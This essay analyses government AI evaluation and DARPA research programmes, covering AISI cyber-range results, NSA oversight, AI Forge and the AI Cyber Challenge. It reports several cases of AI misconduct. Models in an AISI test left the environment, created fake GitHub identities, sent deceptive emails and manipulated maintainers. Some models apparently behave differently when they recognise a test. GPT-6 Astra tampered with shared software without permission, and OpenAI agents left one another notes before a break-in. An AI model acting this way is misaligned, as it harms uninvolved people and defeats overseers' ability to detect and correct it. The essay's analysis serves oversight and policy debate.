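The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept publishing results, which show how quickly an official measure can go out of date. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which would take human experts about 20 hours to complete.

| 2026 | Model | Range | Full solutions |
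|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

No model had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range, before April. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had doubled the number of complete solutions, from 3 in ten attempts to 6 in ten, and was the first model to finish the second range, Cooling Tower. With so few attempts, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The success on Cooling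 Tower makes luck a less likely explanation, and AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change its estimates. This supports the American rule that companies should submit models when they are nearly ready for launch, because an early test could miss much of what the finished model can do.

The two models had "saturated" the institute's tests, in the words of The Decoder, meaning that the ranges could no longer measure improvements in later models. AISI therefore needed a harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, without human help, and carried out original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

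In eight months, AISI's test results went from a first complete solution, on a small, weakly defended network, to routine success on its hardest network. AISI also had to revise its forecasts. It measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a three-year research programme, the first rate would multiply task length by about 23 and the second by about 200. If the February rate held, a program manager who relied on the November figure would underestimate the length of the tasks models could complete by the programme's end by a factor of about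 nine.

Other tests have more room at the top. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware, and on its hard challenges the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. On the easy ones it rose from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. (Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels must be rough.)

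### Safeguards off and no defenders

AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' safeguards switched off. Companies normally train their models to refuse to help with attacks and add filters that block dangerous requests. With these off, the test measures what a model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, stolen the weights or, like a military hacking unit, obtained permission to use the model without them. It overstates what an ordinary customer could do, but it is the right test for an agency worried about strategic surprise, because a foreign intelligence service that stole the model would remove its safeguards.

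The absence of defenders is harder to allow for. AISI says its ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected network, and models are not penalised for setting off alerts. In a real company, somebody might notice an intruder at the fifth step and cut off its access. The attacker also begins inside the network, and in the Zero Energy test a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. The result is good evidence that the models can find weaknesses and combine them into a complete attack, but weak evidence that they would avoid being detected and stopped.

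The distinction matters for how governments classify these models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. A model is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The result seems to meet the second condition, if a simulated network counts as a hardened target. Testing the first condition would require attacks on real systems, which are far harder to run safely.

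### Objections to the NSA's role

Under the executive order, the NSA helps set the standard, and its director then judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider has the access needed to catch a mistake. A developer can't contest the decision and may not see the assessment. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank.

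Secrecy about the benchmark helps stop adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she opposes the arrangement. A practical reason for choosing the NSA is that, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption. Neither is a reason for the same official to both set the standard and apply it.

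The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. The federation suggests MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would judge.

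The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the existing contracts and facilities make this manageable. Time looks like the harder problem, since everything has to fit into 30 days. The centres are independent of the companies, but they depend on contracts from the same government agencies whose judgement they would be checking. Using them would still be an improvement, though they would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

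Early access to a powerful model is valuable, but the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who receive it. It is unclear whether allied governments qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access before an election. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It is difficult to see a security reason for keeping such criteria private, since they wouldn't tell hackers whom to attack, as a list of names might.

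### Is participation really voluntary?

Some critics think the scheme is too weak. The Congressional Research Service points out that it will have gaps if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days are too few. The scheme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, including the strongest Chinese ones. This omission is less serious than it seems because CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking the company, and any agency can do the same, though only after a model's release. Open-weight models also trailed the frontier by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests, which gives some reassurance, though the gap has since narrowed.

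Other critics think the scheme is compulsory in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". The government cleared a wider launch on 8 July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute both call this licensing. In the administration's defence, the delay to GPT-5.6 lasted only about two weeks, and even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

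The evidence since then supports the second group. In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He gives no names and does not say what rejection involved. If he is right, the government has much of the power that section 3(c) of the order disclaims, without the published rules or appeals that would come with a licence.

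VandeHei also describes a case where the system was useful. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did, and the NSA brought forward a public warning to upgrade. The most important warning of the year thus seems to have come from companies talking to officials rather than from a score on the benchmark.

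### Whether tests predict behaviour

A hacking benchmark measures a model's ability but doesn't show how the model will use it when nobody has asked for an attack. NSPM-11 requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and a hacking score measures none of those things. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues more broadly that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's tests.

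During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, two models left the test environment and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. Nolan reported that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, but had not asked for these actions.

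The institute then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked about such an attack separately, the model's answers often described it as harmful, so an evaluator who relied on questions would have been reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also included more remarks that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate might come from better behaviour or from recognising the test, and the difference would matter a great deal to a buyer.

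One practical reply to this criticism is that evaluators can stage realistic situations and watch what a model does. These tests do reveal differences between models. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that other people rely on, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models. But such tests take longer to build than a set of questions, and a model may behave differently in a military network that no evaluator has copied. They can also be dangerous to run. The testing company Irregular made a configuration mistake that let a Meta model onto the internet, where it broke into another company's systems.

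### Reporting duties after release

If testing before release will always miss some problems, the Pentagon needs to hear about those that appear later. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act for this purpose in October 2026. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions, and would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write the detailed rules.

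A contractor would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material. It would also describe its security practices, who can access the weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

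Banks wants to stop insiders and foreign spies from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand worries that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without guardrails. The bill serves Banks's aim better. Theft of model weights is a fairly clear event, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting it is short. Strange behaviour is easier to overlook or explain away, and the seven-day reporting period starts only when the company decides that the behaviour matters. OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, back to early May, when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the notes until it noticed them and judged them important.

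The contract threshold should cover most of the Pentagon's big AI suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. But the duty applies only to contractors, so it might not cover Anthropic, the maker of Mythos. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its new agreements in May 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

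## Choosing research that companies will not do first

After Fisher explained in 2023 how DARPA's AI office stays relevant, the same audience member asked what would happen if AI soon helped everyone in the room to advance so fast that they had to deal with this problem constantly. Fisher replied that the office does its best to stay out of industry's way, according to the transcript that DARPA published. Its staff ask what companies will do and when, and then work on important problems that companies won't get to soon.

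Fisher left two problems to industry: building models that handle images and sound as well as text, and adding new information to a model that has already been trained. Her example of a possible DARPA project was multi-level security, which means keeping secret and top-secret information apart inside one system so that nobody sees more than their clearance allows. DARPA hadn't started on it. She thought the Pentagon might care about it more than companies did, though she said companies might plan to work on it later.

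A problem that OpenAI will solve in ten years can still be worth a three-year programme today, but not one that it will solve next spring. The rule therefore depends on forecasts of what companies will do and when. DARPA's forecasts have been mixed. It was right about multimodal models but too optimistic about adding information.

DARPA applies a different test in IPTO's 2026 call for ideas, which excludes research that "primarily results in evolutionary improvements to the existing state of the art", such as a slightly better chatbot. This test can conflict with Fisher's rule. A radical new design that Google is about to publish would count as revolutionary, but Fisher would still leave it to Google. The call also excludes incremental improvements that only the Navy wants, even though no company will do that work first.

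### Where AI Forge came from

AI Forge is the fullest current application of Fisher's rule. DARPA launched it on 1 June 2026 with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research, and in close collaboration with CAISI. It will pay university teams to work on AI problems that matter to the military and that companies supposedly neglect. DARPA's launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that many such problems "remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications".

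However, the White House chose the subjects, not DARPA. America's AI Action Plan, which it published in July 2025, called for DARPA to work with CAISI and NSF and lead a programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model does what it does. AI control covers techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack. The sentence in the plan that led to the programme does not estimate what companies would do in these areas without the programme, so DARPA could apply Fisher's rule only within limits the White House had set.

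To pick specific problems, DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. It also talked to the people who wrote the plan. The resulting report, *AI Forge*, lists fifteen challenges that the participants agreed on, but does not name the eight companies.

Asking companies what they will do is clearly better than guessing, which was often all Fisher could do in 2023. But the eight companies compete, and none would want to announce next year's research plans in front of the other seven. They also gain if the government pays universities for work they would otherwise fund themselves, especially since the results will be open to everyone. The companies' agreement to the list is therefore only weak evidence that none of them intended to do the work.

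### How the programme works

DARPA leads, and NSF co-leads, the governing council that funds the programme and approves projects. The frontier AI companies form a scientific advisory board, and the defence and intelligence agencies are represented on a national security advisory board. Marge's diagram of the programme shows the companies supplying computing power and credits for using their models, and the national security side supplying use cases and "operationally-relevant data". NSF's assistant director for technology, Erwin Gianchandani, also expects use cases from the intelligence agencies.

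Companies should get early software and a pool of possible recruits in return. On its *AI Forge* programme page, DARPA also promises them more "national security credibility" and a chance to help shape how the government verifies AI systems. That last benefit is slightly awkward, because the companies would influence the tests for their own products.

A non-profit, Riverside Research, manages the forum, as the programme calls this group of universities, companies and agencies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that the forum uses, explains how a university gets funding:

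1. Riverside Research publishes a call, and each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
2. The governing council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day.
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each university.
4. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or possibly more. The cap for the first cycle was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Computing does not count towards the cap and has no fixed limit, so a project could be worth considerably more than its cash budget.

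Marge described the schedule as "6-month venture cycles". A new call comes out about every six months, but each project lasts a year. DARPA also plans to revise the challenges every six months, so the problem a team chose could come up for review twice before the team finishes. A one-year project is still much easier to keep relevant than a three-year programme. If notable models keep appearing at the rate in Marge's list of highlights, about six would come out during a project.

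The first-cycle rules limit the programme to US universities and military academies, excluding national laboratories and federally funded research centres such as MITRE. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. All work must count as "fundamental research", the government's term for research whose results can normally be published freely. Teams should also release what they make under a permissive open-source licence. Both companies and foreign militaries can then easily adopt the results.

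### Two of the fifteen challenges

The report lists five challenges in each of the three areas. Under interpretability, DARPA wants researchers to identify the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions, automate explanations, trace the plans of AI agents, and find ways to judge scientific work done by AI that knows more than human experts. The robustness challenges include training data that an enemy has tampered with, attackers that learn from each attempt, and groups of agents in which some members have been turned against the rest.

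The remaining interpretability challenge concerns failures that appear only after a long series of steps. An agent might read files, write messages and run programs for hours before something goes wrong, and the cause could be a document it misread near the start. DARPA wants methods that find this cause without access to the model's internals. That restriction suits a military customer, who usually can't inspect the weights of a commercial model.

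A common way to explain a single answer from a model is to change one part of the input and see whether the answer changes. This is much harder with long runs. If an agent took 200 steps, an investigator could rerun the task 200 times, altering one step each time. But if the failure required two steps in combination, there would be 19,900 pairs to check (200 × 199 ÷ 2). Models also behave somewhat randomly, so each variation needs several runs, and by then the websites or databases the agent used may have changed. DARPA therefore wants tools that monitor the system continuously, keep a trustworthy record of what it did, and suggest testable causes.

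A robustness challenge on continual learning takes up one of the problems that Fisher left to industry. Most models stop learning when their developers finish training them. A model with continual learning keeps adjusting as new data comes in, which could help a military system cope with new enemy tactics. DARPA thinks retraining a model from time to time is often too slow, and it says openly that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. The main risk is that an enemy who can influence the data can also influence what the model learns.

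A drone might learn to recognise vehicles from its own camera. If the enemy repaints its tanks, the drone should learn the new pattern, but it shouldn't learn from cheap decoys painted the same way. Both appear as a change in the data, and DARPA wants a way for the system to tell them apart. It also wants "online" unlearning, which would remove the effect of malicious data without retraining the whole model.

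Slow attacks are especially hard to notice. Suppose each day's update lowers the model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and an alarm goes off only if accuracy falls by at least one point in a day. The alarm would never go off, and after 100 days the model would have lost ten points. Testing each new version against the original would reveal the decline. But the original test also becomes outdated as the enemy changes, which is why the model uses continual learning.

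DARPA is still leaving others to develop the learning method and wants to make that method secure. This is a sensible way to apply Fisher's rule if the method exists. If companies still have no good way to make large models learn continually, the researchers will have to protect a design that nobody has settled on.

### Progress since the launch

Universities had three weeks to answer the request for information, and each could send only one response, approved by a senior official. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and concluded that they confirmed an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The responses provide little evidence about whether companies are neglecting the problems. They show that universities want research money and access to frontier models, which was already clear.

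In late August 2026 the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions, from MIT and Carnegie Mellon to Central Connecticut State University. The government sponsors included IARPA, US Cyber Command and the CDAO. The site showed no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge* reports that the first cycle has since closed, but DARPA does not appear to have named any winning teams.

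By late August, 13 months had passed since the AI Action Plan. The programme was designed to keep pace with AI, but preparing it had taken at least as long as the year an ordinary DARPA programme might need. Later cycles should be faster, now that the forum exists and the universities know the rules. DARPA seems aware of the risk of delay. In its request for information, it asked each university whether it had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected.

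By October the forum had a new list of nine challenges in four areas, replacing the original fifteen in three, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new area, AI assurance, covers checking difficult results and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. Continual learning no longer has a challenge of its own, although researchers might still study it under a broader heading. DARPA had promised to update the list, and did so less than five months after the launch.

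The new list also renames CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the change is part of a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

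DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. Since each team works on one challenge, most of the original fifteen would probably have no team in the first year. Even ten projects at the full $1.5 million would cost $15 million, about 0.3% of DARPA's annual budget. The list is therefore best read as problems DARPA would like someone to solve, with the agency itself paying for a small part of the work.

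### Code quality, a problem that a company took up

DARPA justifies AI Forge in the challenge report by arguing that these problems "are not the primary focus of private industry" and therefore get too little money. Marge made a stronger claim in his August 2026 slides: "The market will not solve this organically."

A DARPA official expressed a similar doubt about software at a Proposers Day in 2023, when someone asked how much it mattered to DARPA that people verify AI-written code. The official expected companies to generate a lot of code, but was "not so sure" that it would be good or that the companies would care. Models learn from code on the web, much of which is bad. The official recalled a study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which found that security questions usually had a good answer but that it tended to be the tenth one down.

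The office was considering a remedy in which a language model would write a specification (an exact statement of what a program must do), then the program, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. Separate software would check every step of the proof, so nobody would have to trust the model. The official thought language models were well suited to each of these tasks but that combining the tasks could be hard.

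In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had done something close to this for existing software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). In some cases it first found and fixed bugs. Proofs like these used to take experts years, and those for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

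DARPA had correctly predicted where the technology was going but underestimated a company's interest in it. If the agency had started a three-year programme on the idea in January 2024, the teams would have been in their final months when Anthropic published its results. Better advice was hard to get at the time. A US National Academies committee on defence software decided not to recommend how to use AI in systems that must be highly reliable, partly because AI was advancing too rapidly to predict where progress might level off (*Defense Software for a Contested Future*, 2025).

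AI has made bad code more dangerous, which is probably part of the reason a company would work on verified code. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find many flaws in widely used software that Anthropic's own customers depend on. Verified code is worth much more now that a model can find such flaws cheaply than it was when only a few skilled attackers could find them. An estimate of what companies will do can therefore go out of date because of the companies' own products.

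The result only partly addresses DARPA's doubt, which was about the huge amount of new code that customers generate with AI every day. Claude verified existing libraries, and one impressive project doesn't show that companies check new code carefully. The proofs are also narrow. One shows that single-threaded test programs (which do one thing at a time) built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The software in an aircraft or a missile usually does several things at once and has to respond within a fixed time, both of which are harder to prove. A proof also shows only that software meets its specification, and Anthropic has no way to write a specification for a weapon whose requirements are secret.

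### Interpretability inside the companies

Interpretability is a harder test of DARPA's claim, because the White House chose it as one of the programme's three subjects and companies already work on it. Anthropic's interpretability team has tools that translate the activity inside a model into ordinary text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on 3 December, Jack Lindsey described how these tools now underlie monitors that the company runs in production. They are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but a company that uses them in production is clearly not neglecting the field. Smaller firms are also contributing a little. Mace AI is paying for one doctoral student, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*.

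Lindsey's update also contains good evidence for DARPA's side. Anthropic's team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months, as DARPA would expect of a company. The first challenge in the AI Forge report is to find out which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. That is close to the long-term goal that the team has given lower priority, so under Fisher's rule DARPA should take it up.

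But Anthropic's team had full access to some of the best models in the world, and it still changed course at least partly because the problem was hard. A university team with $1.5 million and 12 months may not do better. It may not even be able to look inside a frontier model. In the first cycle, universities get cloud computing and credits for using the companies' models, but ordinary credits let a researcher see a model's outputs, not its weights. Unless the companies agree to give more access, researchers who study internal mechanisms will have to use open-weight models and hope that their findings carry over to frontier models.

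Such a team might do better on the challenge about long failures, which doesn't require access to the weights. A company can look inside its own models, so it has less reason than its customers to develop methods that work from outside. Even this need isn't specifically military. OpenAI had to trace the break-in at Hugging Face back through more than two months of its agents' activity, and any business that leaves a rented agent running for days could face a smaller version of this problem.

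### How much of the list is specific to the military

DARPA's main reply to such examples is that the military has needs that ordinary customers do not. In the challenge report, the agency mentions life-or-death consequences, actions too fast for people to supervise, privacy, secure connections to old equipment, and strict certification. None of these is unique to the armed forces. Hospitals make life-or-death decisions, trading firms act faster than any person can follow, banks run on very old computers, and aircraft makers must get their products certified. All of them would pay for AI that meets these needs.

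The argument is stronger if it starts from what an enemy would do. Another DARPA programme, RADICS, worked on restarting the power grid after a cyberattack. At first the power industry said it already knew how to restart a plant, because it did so after every hurricane. It was less prepared to restart one while an attacker made its sensors give false readings, which a storm wouldn't do. Most companies prepare for accidents and criminals, but a military also has to expect a foreign state to study its systems for years, jam its networks and capture its equipment. And it holds classified data that it can't give to a supplier.

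The table below applies this distinction to the ten challenges on interpretability and robustness in the first list. The judgements are rough, and DARPA would probably dispute some of them.

| Challenge | Who else needs it | What is specific to the military |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the internal causes of decisions | AI companies | Little |
| Explaining long failures from outside | Businesses that rent agents | Little |
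| Automating explanations | AI companies and large customers | Some types of sensor data |
| Tracing an agent's plans | Businesses that run agents | Little |
| Judging AI's scientific work | Drug makers, universities, AI companies | Almost nothing |
| Surviving tampered training data | AI companies | Hidden flaws that appear only in military use |
| Resisting attackers that adapt | Banks, cloud providers, AI companies | More patient and better-funded attackers |
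| Protecting groups of agents | Businesses that run many agents | Enemies that capture or jam some of them |
| Securing continual learning | Fraud detection, for example | Urgent learning from data that an enemy can shape |
| Measuring robustness credibly | Regulators and insurers | Evidence for military certification |

Only the last three depend heavily on military conditions. Two others, on training data and adaptive attackers, are harder for the military, but every frontier AI company also faces them daily. For the other five, the military is one customer among many. Marge's claim that the market will not solve these problems is therefore too strong for at least half of the ten. The weaker claim, that companies have other priorities, is better supported, as Anthropic's decision to concentrate on the next 18 months shows.

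Classified data is the clearest case of a separate military need, and it was Fisher's example in 2023. Yet only one of the fifteen descriptions deals with keeping information at different classification levels separate. AI Forge is also badly placed to study the problem, because it funds open research at universities, publishes the results and excludes the federal laboratories that are used to handling secrets. A university could develop some methods on public data for an agency to apply to classified data, but the university would never see the cases in which its method failed. DARPA may be considering a more closed phase, since it asked universities in June whether they could support classified research.

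Certification is a better fit, and AI Forge isn't DARPA's only attempt at it. Researchers in its AIQ programme are looking for mathematical theories that can predict a model's output with formal guarantees, so that a buyer doesn't have to rely on tests alone. Kitware, the contractor leading the programme's evaluation work, describes it in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*. Another programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, software that draws conclusions by explicit logical steps. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which has slowed its use in critical military systems. CLARA probably fits Fisher's rule better than much of AI Forge does, because the leading companies have focused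 mainly on large neural networks.

Two other reasons to fund AI Forge apply even if companies do the same research. A university can publish unflattering results about a company's models that the company might keep to itself. And the companies' research may never reach the armed forces. The alignment researchers who shared Marge's letter *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) on the online forum LessWrong made the second argument, calling the programme's work a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

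DARPA wants companies to take over the research eventually, and says it aims to make these problems less risky to work on so that frontier AI companies have good reason to invest in them. On that view, a company starting work on one of the challenges is a sign of success, unless it would have done the same work at about the same time anyway. DARPA plans to judge AI Forge by its new techniques and by whether it creates a lasting partnership with shared tools and benchmarks. Neither measure would show whether the programme made anything happen sooner.

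When the governing council revises the list every six months, it can ask the companies what they have started working on and drop those problems. It doesn't seem to have done this for the second list, which still includes checking the scientific work of AI that exceeds human expertise, now under AI assurance. Companies that sell AI to scientists have an obvious commercial reason to solve that problem themselves.

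## Designing programmes that can change or stop

Companies may take up a neglected problem after DARPA has started a programme on it, as Anthropic did with verified code, so DARPA also needs programmes that it can change or stop. At the November 2023 Proposers Day, officials from its AI office described starting with small programmes, stopping programmes early, running competitions whose entrants could use each new model, and passing results to military users more quickly.

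### Small starts and early stops

DARPA's leaders borrowed an idea from start-up companies and called it the minimum viable program. A program manager states one core hypothesis and designs the smallest programme that could prove or disprove it. If the hypothesis holds, the agency wants to "double down and expand that", according to answers DARPA published. First programmes therefore become shorter, and larger investments may follow.

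Small programmes also need less evidence before they start. An official asked for "messier, earlier, half-baked" proposals and would approve one if it was disruptive, mattered to national security and did not violate the laws of physics. Accepting proposals at this stage could save much of the year that new managers often spend studying an idea. The officials admitted the agency was still working out what the approach meant in practice.

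Programmes that start small produce only small results unless somebody funds the next stage. At a later Proposers Day, DARPA officials described a Transition Council that gives more money to programmes that have achieved their "technical miracle". Before the council existed, managers largely had to find military buyers themselves, and one official thought it natural that only one or two programmes reached that point.

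Fisher said DARPA would end a programme and do something else if outside progress "outmatched" it. She did not say how staff would measure this or how often they would check. The manager who designed the programme and the teams whose salaries depend on it have reason to put off the decision. The rule would be more convincing if someone other than the manager compared the programme with the best commercial model at scheduled times.

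### Handing over results as they appear

Constellation, a joint effort of DARPA and US Cyber Command, puts research results into operational use while the programme that produced them continues. Its staff continually search the AI office's research for tools, findings or exploits that Cyber Command could use now. Contractors who know both research and operational software then make them robust, document them and deliver them to operators.

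This suits hacking because an exploit can become useless as soon as a vendor fixes the flaw. Less is also lost when a programme ends early, because users already have the useful parts. But the method works best for software that can be split into pieces, and in 2023 DARPA still called Constellation a "very early stage" experiment. Officials hoped to extend it to the rest of the agency if it worked.

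### The AI Cyber Challenge

Fisher's main example of a programme that could keep up was the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Competitors built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The idea came partly from a paper showing that ChatGPT, with no special preparation, was roughly as good at this as purpose-built tools. ChatGPT's most common output was a request for more information, and it fixed more flaws once people supplied the details.

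DARPA ran the competition with ARPA-H, its civilian counterpart for health research, and offered $29.5 million in prizes, according to DARPA (2024). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied model credits, and Microsoft supplied cloud computing. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge had used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, according to the winning team's *ATLANTIS* (2025). The new competition used real software, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted flaws.

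The fullest account of the final is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 tasks, 48 of which counted. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Some tasks covered a whole codebase and others only a recent change. A system could earn points in four ways:

- 1 to 2 points for an input that proves a flaw exists, for example by crashing the program
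- 3 to 6 points for a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working
- 0.5 to 1 point for judging correctly whether a warning from another tool is real
- up to 7 points for grouping the evidence about one flaw correctly, with a loss of up to 7 for getting it wrong

Points for the first three fell by half between the start of a task and its deadline. The organisers also cut a team's score on a task if many of its submissions were wrong. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit a formula in which a team with a share r of correct submissions keeps 1 − (1 − r)⁴ of its points. At 90% accuracy it loses almost nothing, at 50% about 6%, and at 40% about 13%. The penalty decided second place. Theori had 227 points before it and Trail of Bits had 220, but Theori lost 16.3 points, finished third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

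### From semifinal to final

The organisers of a two-year competition in a fast-moving field need a chance to correct its rules, and the semifinal in August 2024 exposed two faults. The first was that teams could get credit for a patch only if their own system had first proved the flaw, which hurt systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's proofs. The second was that each piece of software had a custom set-up, so the organisers switched to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that already had a standard way of building over 1,000 open-source projects. They then held three unscored practice rounds before the final.

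| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 at first count, later 25 |

Most of the improvement was in finding flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) makes this slightly harder to see because it gives 68% as the share of "vulnerabilities identified" that teams patched. The figure is actually the share of all 63 vulnerabilities.

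The two rounds are hard to compare, however, because the second had different planted flaws and better rules, and the teams had another year of engineering, newer models and far more credits. The results therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the models.

The real flaws are better evidence of practical value because nobody planted them for the systems to find. Every finalist found at least one. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws found in ten projects, and 12 that the systems also patched. DARPA's first count had 11 patches, all for Java programs and none for the six flaws in C, the older language used for much basic infrastructure.

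DARPA also reported an average cost of $152 per task, and compared it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders who report bugs. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, judgement or grouping, so one flaw could count as several tasks. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one patched. A single team would have spent less, because all seven were searching for the same flaws. None of these figures includes the prizes or two years of engineering.

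Money did not limit the systems during the final. The teams spent only 38% of their combined budgets, including $82,000 on language models.

### What the models contributed and what the teams built

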